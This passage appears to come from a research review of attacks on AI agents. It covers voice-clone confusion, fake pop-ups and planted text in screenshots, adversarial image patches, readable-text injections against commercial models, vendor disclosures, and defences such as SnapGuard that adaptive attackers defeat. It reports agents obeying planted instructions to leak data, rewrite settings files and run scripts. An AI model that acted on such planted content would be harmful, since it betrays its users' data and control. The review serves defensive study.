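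In *Wake-Cue-ASR*, Mei, Yan and colleagues (2026) give their system the wake word as text. The system finds where somebody says it in the recording and learns to follow that person's voice, without having to cut out the wake word and make an embedding from it. A language model then writes out the command or produces a special token that means "reject". On a difficult smart-home test, the system rejected 91.56% of speech from other people. But it got about 16% of the characters wrong in the commands it was supposed to transcribe, which is a lot for an agent that acts on them.

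That test used ordinary speakers, not attackers, and more than 8% of the other people's speech still got through. The method also accepts anyone who says the wake word, so it could help protect a conversation the owner has started, but it can't stop a stranger from starting one.

As with enrolled voices, the agent still has to decide what each person may ask for. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scripted group conversations in which nobody attacks the agent. In one set, someone asks for an action that only another person can authorize, and that other person may have approved it, refused it or not yet decided. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 76.0% of these cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 79.2%. The leading models made mistakes about people's roles and permissions even when they had clean transcripts, so better separation of voices would not prevent all of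 these mistakes.

A rule that blocks every second speaker would also be wrong for many homes. Two partners planning a holiday may both want to give the agent instructions, and CADV cannot record that both are allowed to do so.

### A second voice cloned from the user's

CADV looks for a difference between two voices. Liu and colleagues say it can be less reliable when the second voice is a replayed recording of the user or a high-quality clone. They tested neither case and leave both to future work, so the 96% detection rate does not cover these attacks.

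A good voice clone's embedding is close to the original speaker's, so CADV would probably attribute both tracks to one speaker. That would fail one of its conditions, and a single failed condition is enough to let the recording through.

The first step, separating the voices, might also work less well against a clone. *Robustness of Speech Separation Models for Similar-pitch Speakers* (Lay, Zaczek and colleagues, 2024) tested MossFormer, the predecessor of CADV's separator. On recordings unlike its training data, MossFormer separated voices of similar pitch less cleanly than voices of different pitch, scoring 15.4 decibels against 17.9 on a measure where higher is better. A clone would normally have a similar pitch to the original. The test used only four speakers and no clones, so it indicates a likely weakness but not its size.

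CADV would still make the attack harder, because the attacker would need a recording of this particular user. A colleague or an ex-partner could get one more easily than a stranger on a train.

An anti-spoofing detector could check the secondary track for signs of synthesis, but it might not work well. The separator rebuilds each voice with a neural network, which may add irregularities to genuine speech similar to those from neural codecs. The detector also would not help against a live bystander, whose voice is real.

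Overlapping speech offers a clue that a bank's phone line does not, because one person cannot say two different sentences at once. Two simultaneous tracks in the same voice should therefore raise suspicion, but CADV treats a match as a sign that nothing is wrong. Reversing the rule would not be simple, because imperfect separation can leave parts of the user's voice in both tracks, and the agent might then block people who were talking to it alone.

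## Fake pop-ups and planted text on an agent's screen

An agent reading a screen receives content from strangers through the same channel as everything else, as does an agent listening through an open microphone. The agent reading a screen therefore has to judge from appearance and wording what belongs to the user's task.

Users describe a goal and leave out most of the steps, so an agent has to learn them from the screen. Someone who asks for the cheapest hotel in Lisbon does not mention the cookie notice, the sign-in page or the "Continue" button. Some tasks even consist of following a stranger's instructions, such as installing a program the way a forum post describes. An agent that ignored every instruction on the screen would finish few tasks. An advertisement or a message can therefore pass for part of the task just by looking like the next step.

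A screenshot also leaves out facts that matter for security. It shows a button's label but not the address the button opens. Browser agents, which work only inside a web browser, often receive a list of the page's links and buttons along with the screenshot. Other agents get a screenshot with a numbered tag on everything they can click.

### The pop-up study

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) inserted fake pop-ups into two standard tests for agents. OSWorld sets tasks on a desktop computer, such as changing the browser's search engine, and VisualWebArena sets tasks on websites. The team chose 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena. The agents ran on five models from 2024, all since superseded: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

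An attacker could show an agent such a pop-up by buying advertising space, exploiting a flaw in a website to add content, or emailing a clickable image. The attacker does not need the model's weights. The pop-ups were designed to look suspicious, and an experienced person would normally have ignored them.

When a pop-up was on the screen, the agents clicked on it in 92.7% of their actions on OSWorld and 73.1% on VisualWebArena. The share of tasks they completed fell by 47%. They clicked on a blank pop-up in less than 4% of actions, so they were responding to the text rather than the rectangle. On OSWorld, agents with numbered tags and extra page information clicked almost as often as agents that had only the screenshot.

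One agent could add a dozen clicks to the total behind these percentages, because clicking the pop-up had no effect in the experiment and the pop-up could appear again at the next step. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knew what the user had asked for, which a real advertiser rarely does. When they replaced that knowledge with a guess based on the screen's contents, the average fell to about a third.

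But a real attacker may need only one click, so Zhang, Yu and Yang also counted the share of tasks in which the agent clicked at least once. In one test with a defence in place, the agent clicked in 5.9% of steps but in 32% of tasks.

The agents wrote out their reasoning before each action. Under attack, this reasoning often just repeated the pop-up's text, but in some cases it described the correct next step while the agent clicked where the attacker wanted. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

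### VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent under attack will go beyond a click and leak or delete a file. Its 306 test cases run on working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, the user requests something ordinary, and a pop-up, chat message or email contains instructions for the agent to do something else. More than half of the cases combine theft of private data with another unauthorised action.

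Any seller or sender of email could mount this black-box attack without knowing the user's request or how the agent works. A majority vote of three language models determined whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. The vote matched human judgements 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completions.

Two of the eight agents ran on Anthropic's computer-use software, which gave them full access to a machine. The other six ran on Browser Use, an open-source program for browser agents. The table gives results for four of the eight, with attempted attacks first and completed attacks second.

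| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 6% / 4% | 18% / 12% | 1% / 0% | 54% / 51% | 46% / 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 48% / 32% | 59% / 37% | 19% / 17% | 59% / 46% | 39% / 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Browser Use | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 97% | 23% / 17% | 42% / 37% |
| GPT-5, Browser Use | 100% / 97% | 100% / 84% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 77% | 57% / 50% |

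These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are out of date, but the two rows for Sonnet 3.7 are still worth comparing. On the three websites, the model nearly always followed the attacker's instructions in Browser Use, but much less often in Anthropic's software. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the protective layers that Anthropic added. That can't be the whole explanation, because the protected agent did worse on Messenger and the two did equally well on email. The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases.

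An agent's susceptibility also depends on the task the user gives it. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when it had to reply to emails, but in 17% when it only had to summarise them. A request to send something is much more plausible when the agent is already writing messages than when it is only reading them. Users can therefore lower the risk by giving an agent the narrowest task that meets their needs.

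### Attempted and completed attacks

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that start on a web page and reach the user's own computer, and it too counts attempted and completed attacks separately. Its test environment connects a virtual Linux computer to copies of a discussion forum, a file-sharing site and a workplace chat. The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, such as in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file, and tries to make the agent damage the user's computer or send out the user's files.

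The benchmark pairs 9 ordinary tasks with 24 attacks and words each pair in four ways, which makes 864 cases. In every case the agent has come to the page for instructions, so the planted text sits among material the agent is supposed to follow. A language model judged whether the agent attempted the attack, and a program checked the state of the computer afterwards to determine whether the agent completed it. In the main experiment the researchers placed each agent directly on the page with the planted text, ran each case three times, and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of the three runs.

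| Agent | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Operator, OpenAI's agent at the time, asked the user before critical actions and paused when it detected a possible prompt injection. The figures in the last row are low because the researchers assumed that an attentive user would then stop the attack. With a user who clicked "yes" to everything, Operator completed four times as many attacks.

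A weak agent can look safe in such a test because it fails to complete the attack. On the forum, GPT-4o followed the attacker's instructions and tried to steal the user's data in 88% of the relevant cases, but it never managed to create the file, copy the data and post it. Counting only completed thefts would have given it a perfect safety score.

### What happens as agents improve

The same clumsiness protects agents in more realistic conditions, when they have to find the page themselves. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues tested this on 50 of the most dangerous cases. The abstract published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, gives a highest attack success rate of 50%. A later version, which adds newer models, gives a highest rate of 83%.

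For an attack to succeed, three things have to happen in turn:

attack success rate = (agent reaches the planted text) × (agent attempts the attack, having reached it) × (agent finishes, having attempted it)

The researchers went through the runs by hand and recorded how each one ended. Their counts give these values:

| Agent | Reaches the text | Attempts | Finishes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
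| Operator, user approves everything | 78% | 59% | 91% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% | 91% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78% | 77% | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5 attempted the attack about equally often once they had reached it. Opus 4.5 scored much worse because it rarely got lost and nearly always finished, the same skill that made it more useful to its owner.

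Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 3.7 both had a 50% attack success rate, but for different reasons. Opus 4.6 reached the planted text in every run. In half of the runs it followed the text and completed the attack, and in the other half it recognised the attack and carried on with the user's task. Opus 4.5 recognised the attack and carried on in only 3 of 46 runs. This was an improvement in security that a tester would miss by comparing only the two 50% scores.

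Ordinary progress raises the first and third factors towards 100%, so in the end an agent's safety rests on the second. Attempts are thus a better guide than completed attacks to how a more capable successor will behave if nobody improves its defences. (With about 50 cases per agent, each success rate has a margin of error of 10 to 15 points. The cases were also the ones on which earlier agents had done worst, so none of these rates is an average for everyday use.)

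Opus 4.6 dates from early 2026, and later models resist fixed attacks even better, but an attacker who adapts regains much of the lost success rate. Xiong, He and colleagues report in *SIR* that, on 50 RedTeamCUA tasks, adapting a fixed attack raised its success rate from 16% to 54% against Claude Opus 4.6, from 4% to 24% against Opus 4.8, and from 0% to 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's own task.

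### Flaws in browsers on the market

Benchmarks use copies of websites and invented files, but security researchers have also found these weaknesses in products, beginning with the first AI browsers in 2025. TechNadu's *Agentic AI Browser Vulnerabilities Expose Critical Security Gaps and Unprecedented Risks* describes tests by the security company Guardio in which Perplexity's Comet browser bought goods from a fake shop and acted on a phishing email.

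*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, October 2025) disclosed a flaw in Comet, a browser that let users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. Text too faint for a person to notice could still reach the model, which treated it as a command. In another browser, Fellou, the text did not have to be hidden. Asking Fellou to open a page was enough to send the page's visible text to its model, where it could override the user's request.

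Chaikin and Kaul Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but their diagnosis matches the academic work. Both products put the user's words and the page's words into one prompt without a clear boundary, then let the model act with the user's logins. Brave told Perplexity about the flaw on October 1 and published it on October 21, while Fellou had two months' notice. Brave's timeline records no fix from either company.

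Another set of flaws in Comet took longer to become public. The security company Zenity found that planted text could make Comet take over a user's password manager if the user was signed in to it. Comet would meanwhile show the user a harmless answer. CyberScoop reports that Zenity told Perplexity about the flaws in 2025 and that a fix followed in February 2026.

Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven AI browsers in early 2026 and found that in four of them, an instruction planted on one page could make the agent read data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). This got around the same-origin policy, a rule browsers have followed since 1995 that stops one website from reading another's data. The browser still enforced the policy against websites, but the agent could see every site that its user could.

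In June 2026 the security company LayerX tested six AI browsing tools, including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, with a page disguised as a game (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). All six leaked sensitive data. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of that month (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*).

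In August, Zahn (2026, *Claude, Gemini, Comet*) reported that a single email could hijack five browser agents, including Claude in the mode that asks the user's permission before it acts. Zahn advises users not to rely on that permission prompt and to restrict where the agent can act. Another of the five was Atlas, which OpenAI was about to close on August 9. Attackers can also target agents without planted text. In July, researchers showed that another browser extension could forge the click that starts a task in Claude for Chrome (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

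Vendors disagree about whether all of this is a fault. Forkast describes their responses to a finding called Intent Collision, in which the agent merges an attacker's goal with the user's. Some promised to reduce the risk. Others said the agent was working as intended, since an agent with access to the whole browser will naturally carry information between sites. That argument has some merit, because a user may well want an agent to copy a flight time from an email into a calendar, but it means those vendors' users can't expect a fix.

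A disclosure proves that an attack worked at least once on a particular version of a product. It doesn't show how often the attack succeeds, and the vendor may have changed the product since. Taken together, the disclosures are still informative, because researchers kept finding the same weakness in new products for a year after it was published.

### Warnings in the system prompt

The easiest defence to implement is a warning in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Every benchmark in this section tested such warnings, and they worked poorly.

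Zhang, Yu and Yang first told the agents to ignore pop-ups. This made almost no difference, perhaps because the agents could not tell a pop-up from the rest of the screen. A more specific warning, which also covered instructions to click, cut the attack success rate by about a quarter. Repeating a warning at every step worked much better and produced the 5.9% figure mentioned earlier. Even then, the agent completed only 8% of its tasks, compared with 18% without an attack. A slight rewording of the attack then raised the share of tasks with at least one click from 32% to 44%.

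In VPI-Bench, a warning lowered attack success rates for some combinations of model and website and raised them for others. In RedTeamCUA, about half of the attacks in a high-risk sample still succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and against Operator without its checks. Two add-on detectors did no better on RedTeamCUA, and the best version found 30% of the planted instructions.

In the most recent test, from November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used pop-ups that look like everyday notices, such as a request to sign in again (*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*). Nothing on the screen is openly malicious, because the harm lies in where the button leads. Without a defence, an agent that worked from screenshots alone completed the attacker's task in 92.0% of runs. With three different warnings, the figure was between 96.5% and 98.7%.

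Showing the agent a few worked examples of cautious reasoning reduced the rate to 36.9%, more than a warning did. The same examples did not help a browser agent built on the same model.

### How SnapGuard inspects a screenshot

A separate detector can check each screenshot before the agent sees it. Many existing prompt-injection detectors need text, which a screenshot does not directly provide, and checking every image with a large vision-language model is slow. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a faster alternative that uses no language model and looks for two signs.

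The first is an unusually smooth picture. At each pixel *x*, SnapGuard measures the gradient *g*, which is how sharply the brightness changes there, and then calculates how much this varies over the whole image:

φ = average of |g|² − (average of |g|)²

A typical web page mixes photographs, small print, icons and blank space, so its gradients vary a lot and φ is high. Du and colleagues observed that malicious content tends to reduce this variation. In their examples, two harmless screenshots scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard raises an alarm when φ falls below a threshold, which the team set so that at most 5% of a set of harmless images would trigger it.

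The second sign is text written to make the agent act. SnapGuard extracts the text from the screenshot with optical character recognition (OCR). It then inverts the brightest areas and runs OCR again, which can reveal faint writing on a pale background. It searches the combined text for four types of phrase: prompts to click or interact, requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override the user's instructions.

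The team tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious images from eight kinds of attack and 948 harmless ones. It caught 66% of the attacks on average and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless images, for an F1 score of 0.75. GPT-4o, asked to judge the same images, caught 55% of the attacks and raised no false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.71.

SnapGuard's higher F1 score depends on which kinds of attack are in the test. GPT-4o matched or beat SnapGuard on all five kinds that use page content such as pop-ups and messages, catching 80% to 93% of them, while SnapGuard caught 70% to 82%. GPT-4o caught almost none of the attacks that rely on computed changes to pixels. SnapGuard caught more of those, but only 13% of one kind.

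SnapGuard's clear advantage is speed. It takes 1.81 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent reading text, while GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds. Over a task with fifty screenshots, SnapGuard would add about a minute and a half of waiting and GPT-4o about twelve minutes. SnapGuard also runs without a graphics processor. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, however, and a newer one might narrow the speed gap.

False alarms are the larger problem. The 9% false-alarm rate averages 4% for images with embedded text and 14% for screenshots of web pages and applications, which are mostly what a computer-use agent sees. At 14%, an agent that takes fifty screenshots during a task would set off about seven false alarms. If one screenshot in a thousand contained an attack, only about one alarm in 200 would be real.

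### Attackers who know the defence

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also tested SnapGuard independently. It was the most effective defence in their study against fixed pop-ups, reducing the share of completed attacks from 92.0% to 24.3% for the screenshot agent and from 89.3% to 15.9% for the browser agent. It raised no false alarms in 60 runs on harmless pages, but these covered only 20 different pages, too few to contradict the 14% rate.

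But nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from the smoothness check, which often reacted to plain borders around the page or to a sparse layout. Legitimate pages can have these features too, so SnapGuard was detecting the look of these test pages rather than the deception.

The researchers then let the attacker learn how each defence worked, without access to its weights, and try up to ten versions of the pop-up, including the original. The rate of completed attacks against SnapGuard rose to 78.3% for the screenshot agent and 80.6% for the browser agent. Against the worked examples of cautious reasoning, the rate rose from 36.9% to 69.8%. The average across all the defences was about 92% for both agents.

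Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and the pop-ups might work less often on a large commercial model. But pages that the team had prepared against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on two other models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, succeeding in 84% to 95% of runs, depending on the model and the type of agent.

One defence in the study, DeAction, checks whether each action the agent proposes fits the user's task. It cut the completion rate of attacks on the screenshot agent to 60.9%, but the rate rose to 88.3% once the attacker adapted. It also interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs by the browser agent.

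Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained a detector on the attack pages, which reduced completed attacks to 0% for both agents. The detector, WARD, is a small vision-language model that classifies pages as malicious or harmless. They then tested the retrained detector on the same pop-ups with legitimate notices and no harmful link. Its false alarm rate rose from 1.1% before retraining to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the browser agent, so it had largely learned to flag pop-ups in general.

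## Image patches and planted text against open and commercial models

A fake pop-up uses words that a person at the screen could read. An attacker who has a model's weights can instead make small computed changes to a picture, so that a person sees an ordinary wallpaper while the model outputs a command. This works very well on the model the attacker prepared the picture for, and seldom on others. Readable text is cruder, but it also works on commercial models whose weights only the company has.

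### Malicious Image Patches

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked an agent that controls a Windows computer and runs on the open Llama 3.2 Vision models. They altered a patch of the desktop wallpaper or of a picture in a social media post, which the agent captured whenever it took a screenshot for an ordinary task. Anyone who can post a picture or buy an advertisement could deliver such a patch, but preparing one requires the weights of the agent's model.

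The attacker wanted the agent to either open a pornographic website or fill the computer's memory with junk. The agent runs whatever program its model writes, so the team counted an attack as successful when the model wrote the attacker's program exactly.

A patch prepared for one request and one screen always worked on that pair. It also worked in 31% to 100% of trials when the user asked for something else, but never when the rest of the screen looked different. Patches prepared on twelve requests and twelve screens also worked on new requests and new screens. They succeeded every time when the model always output its most likely next word, and in 75% to 90% of trials when it sampled words with normal randomness. As with AudioHijack, the attacker therefore doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

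Changing other parts of the agent weakened the attack but did not stop it. When the team swapped the software that marks buttons and text on each screenshot, the patches still succeeded in 24% to 98% of trials. When the agent encountered the post partway through a task, on a screen the team had not prepared for, they succeeded in 38% to 67%.

Changing the model did stop the attack. The team prepared one patch for three Llama models at once, and it succeeded at least 92% of the time on each. It failed on a fourth model, even though that was the base version of one of the three, before it was trained to follow instructions.

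Aichberger and colleagues argue that if agents became as popular as chatbots, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. But the attacker would have to get the picture to a huge number of agents running a suitable model. The researchers also suggest that a patch could spread by itself by making an agent repost the picture, but they leave this to future work.

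### AgentHijack and the steps from output to damage

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied overlapping voices, traced attacks beyond the model's harmful commands to their effects on the computer's files. They placed altered images on a software project's page and a copy of a Chinese programming blog, then gave five open models harmless tasks that led them to these pages. The attacker had 15 goals, such as copying the user's private login key, changing a settings file or shutting down a VPN.

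With two pages and four harmless tasks for every goal, each model faced 120 cases, which makes 600 in all. The team measured success at three stages:

1. The model's response contains the attacker's complete command.
2. The action parser, the software that turns the model's response into keystrokes and clicks, accepts the response as the attacker's intended action.
3. A check of the computer afterwards finds the damage, such as a copied key or a stopped service.

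Success fell from 84.5% at the first stage to 47.0% at the second and 20.3% at the third. Put another way, about 56% of the commands that the models wrote became actions, and about 43% of those actions did what the attacker wanted:

0.845 × 0.556 × 0.433 ≈ 0.203

| Model | Command in the response | Parser accepts the action | Damage done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
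| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

Many attacks failed at the parser because the response had the wrong format. Aguvis-7B often wrote explanations or broken fragments instead of an action. On live pages, UI-TARS-1.5-7B tended to produce a single click or an unrelated action. Attacks that got past the parser could still fail because the agent typed into the wrong window, performed steps in the wrong order or lacked permissions. EvoCUA-8B often kept inspecting the page without acting, while the two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task.

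Part of the first drop may come from how Liu and colleagues measured it. In places they describe the first stage as an offline test on saved screenshots, whereas the other two stages come from live runs. A live browser redraws, crops and compresses the image, which can spoil a finely tuned patch.

Most of these losses are accidental rather than the result of defences, so they may shrink as agents improve, as in RedTeamCUA. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, for example, wrote the attacker's command every time but did no damage, largely because it was bad at carrying out a sequence of actions. But model size alone doesn't predict the outcome, since the attacks did damage four times as often on the smaller Qwen model as on the larger one.

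The attacker also had some advantages. The team used the target model's weights to prepare each patch, and every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typed commands. Opening one would have been a much stranger step for an agent that was only comparing hotel prices.

The patches were also sensitive to position. In a separate test, a patch produced the attacker's command in 11 of 12 trials when placed where the team intended, and in none of 96 trials when placed elsewhere on the page. A change in the site's layout might therefore stop a patch from working.

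The user might not notice when an attack succeeded. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file for the attacker, then went back to installing the software its user had asked for.

### Why fine pixel changes transfer badly

An attacker targeting a closed commercial model has to rely on transfer, where an attack prepared on other models also works on the target. Researchers have found this surprisingly hard with images. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes tests on more than 40 models in which no altered image broadly defeated the safety training of models it was not prepared for. Transfer partly worked between models that had started from identical weights.

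In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026; not the AudioHijack team) tried the same approach on recent commercial models. They used two methods that relied only on computed pixel changes, with no limit on how visible the changes could be. One of the methods drew on three open vision-language models at once. Both had a 0% success rate on all six target models, whether the goal was to extract private data or trigger a tool call.

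One explanation comes from Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, who distinguish changing a model's input from changing its internal representation of that input. They start with a simple network:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ turns the input *x* into a list of internal numbers, the representation, and *w* combines those numbers into an output. A second network can compute exactly the same function with its internal numbers rotated by some matrix *Q*, provided that its *w* is rotated to match. If an attacker changes the input, the outputs of both networks change by the same amount, because they are the same function. But suppose the attacker adds a change δ to the representation:

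change in the first network = w · δ

change in the second network = w · (Qδ)

If each network has two internal numbers, with *w* = (1, 0) and δ = (0.5, 0), the first network's output changes by 0.5. If *Q* is a quarter turn, then Qδ is (0, 0.5) and the second network's output doesn't change. For a random rotation of *H* numbers, the effect on the second network averages about √(2/(πH)) of the original in size, which is slightly more than 1% for 4,096 numbers.

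Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input of a vision-language model, while an image acts more like a change to the model's internal representation. Two models receive the same word when given "delete", but each has learned its own way of turning a picture into vectors. The team's experiments support this argument. Text they prepared to defeat the safety training of two models worked up to 100% of the time on some other models, but never on others. Altered images worked on other models only when the models' internal representations were closely aligned.

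Many real models contain similar image encoders, and image changes computed on some models transfer quite well to others when the attacker only wants to change what a model recognizes in an image. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered 1,000 photos so that models would describe a different picture. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the description of the altered photo matched the description of the target picture closely enough. The attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average across six commercial models, including 69.6% on GPT-5.5. In August 2026 the team tested five newer models, among them Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the average was 66.7%. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive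 Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a 76.5% success rate for a similar attack on Claude 4.7.

Making a model produce a short phrase is harder. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) combined computed changes with faint text in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their method succeeded in 53% to 58% of cases on GPT-5 and 79% to 81% on Gemini 2.5, but in only 2% to 8% on Claude 4.5, as judged by a language model that accepted fairly loose matches. When Chen and colleagues used this method to trigger exact tool calls, it succeeded in 10% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

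A likely reason is that a description can be roughly right, whereas a tool call needs the exact name of the tool and every detail in the right format. If a picture gave the model a 90% chance of producing each token correctly, the model would get a whole 30-token call right about 4% of the time. The user's request also pulls the model towards a different answer. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation but present it as a hypothesis.

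Transferred pixel changes are therefore a poor way to plant an instruction in a closed model, but they can supply false evidence, because that only requires changing what the model recognizes in the image.

### Readable text against three commercial models

Chen and colleagues had far more success with readable text added to images of documents. For this black-box attack, the attacker needs ordinary paid access to the model, patience for many attempts, and a way to get the image to the user's agent, such as sending an invoice. A person who looked carefully at the document could read the added text, but people often give documents to an agent so that they don't have to read them.

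In each of 100 cases, the user asked a question about a document. The model also had a tool and was instructed to use it only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attacker wanted the model to use the tool anyway, for instance to transfer money or delete a software project. An attempt counted as successful only if the model actually called the right tool with exactly the details the attacker wanted.

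In a second test, the model's instructions included made-up personal information about the user, such as health conditions and finances, and told the model not to reveal it. The attacker wanted one particular piece of this information.

| Model | Unwanted tool call | Private information revealed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 99% |

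On three open models, the attack triggered the tool call in 85% to 100% of cases. Planted instructions in the style of VPI-Bench, tested for comparison, triggered it in 9% of cases on GPT-5.5, 0% on Opus 4.7 and 18% on Gemini. A developer who tested only those older instructions might have concluded that Opus 4.7 was immune.

These rates come from tests in which the attacker knew the user's question and could practise on the same model, advantages that a stranger sending an invoice often wouldn't have. The attack succeeded less often under harder conditions. Images prepared on Opus 4.7 triggered the tool call in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. When the team moved the planted text to a different document with a different question, the attack succeeded in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. As Gupta and colleagues' theory predicts, readable text transferred between models,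 which computed pixel changes had failed to do.

Chen and colleagues supplied each image as part of the user's message, as happens when somebody uploads a file to a chatbot. They did not test images that arrive as a tool's output, which may happen when an agent opens a web page or takes a screenshot. They expect the attack to be weaker in that case because the instruction hierarchy ranks tool output below the user. That is plausible, but the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found is a reason to test it.

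### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can connect to chat services such as Discord. An agent in a public channel receives messages from strangers, so OpenClaw wraps these messages in warnings and tells its model not to follow instructions in outside material.

Chen and colleagues built a simulation of such an agent and attacked it as an ordinary member of the channel. They tried to make it overwrite one of its settings files, which it loads as trusted instructions every time it starts. If the attack worked, the attacker's words would move from the least trusted part of the model's input to the most trusted and stay there until somebody noticed.

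With text messages alone, the attack succeeded in 0% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combining a message with an image raised those rates to 90% and 100%, respectively. The team counted only cases where the agent posted no reply in the channel, so other members would have seen nothing unusual.

The researchers then attacked a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, in an isolated environment with invented data. One image and one message made it rewrite its settings file. When they next asked it to download and run a script, it did.

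The successful attack included a text message written to get around OpenClaw's warnings, so the results do not show that an image could do this alone. The attacker could also talk to the agent directly, unlike somebody who can only leave a comment on a web page. But strangers can do the same with any bot in a public channel. The team reported its findings to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Warnings, compression and text extraction

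Chen and colleagues retested the images they had prepared for tool calls against seven simple defences. The figures are attack success rates.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to use only tools the user asks for | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
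| Resampling (halve the resolution, then restore it) | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text, with suspected instructions removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Extracted text, unfiltered but marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. Resampling nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 but left it working more than half the time on Gemini. Warnings greatly reduced the attack's success on Opus 4.7 and Gemini but had little effect on GPT-5.5. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence that worked on another company's model will work on its own, and might have to choose again after an upgrade.

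JPEG compression and resampling work by blurring the planted text, but they also blur the rest of the document, including the small print the user may be asking about. The tests covered only attacks, so they didn't measure how many ordinary questions the models would have got wrong because of the blurring.

Compression does not reliably defend against computed pixel changes either. In Jia and colleagues' tests on six commercial models, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it, reduced it to 60.5%. Aichberger and colleagues mention recompression and blurring as possible defences against their patches but did not test them, and warn that both could make the agent less accurate.

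To extract the text separately, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, copied out the text of each document. In two of the three versions, it also removed anything that looked like a planted instruction. But the main model still received the original image along with the copy, so the planted text reached it anyway. This may be why removing suspicious text barely helped GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues did not test passing on only the cleaned text. That would keep the planted instruction from the main model if GPT-5-mini removed it, but the main model would also lose the charts, signatures and layout.

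The version that marked the extracted text as untrusted did best overall, even though it removed nothing. With only 100 cases per figure, small differences in the table may be chance. The difference between 5% and 16% on Gemini is probably real, but the one between 6% and 3% on Opus 4.7 is too small to support a conclusion.

All of these results are optimistic about the defences, because the team prepared the images against unprotected models and added the defences afterwards. The 4% for GPT-5.5 is therefore the success rate of images that were not designed to survive resampling. An attacker who knew about the resampling could refine the images with it applied. SnapGuard did far worse once attackers learned how it worked.

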